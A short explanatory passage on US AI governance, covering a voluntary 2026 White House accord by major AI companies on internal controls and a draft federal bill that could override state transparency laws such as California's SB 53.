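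The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, they called it a "joint commitment" to "robust internal controls". The accord provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. All of these companies except SpaceX had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would do internal and external testing, again with no penalty for breaking the promise.

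Congress could replace the state laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, with a transparency framework similar to those in California and New York. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal government had the tests and qualified assessors to replace them. During that gap, companies could break their own frameworks without penalty under SB 53.
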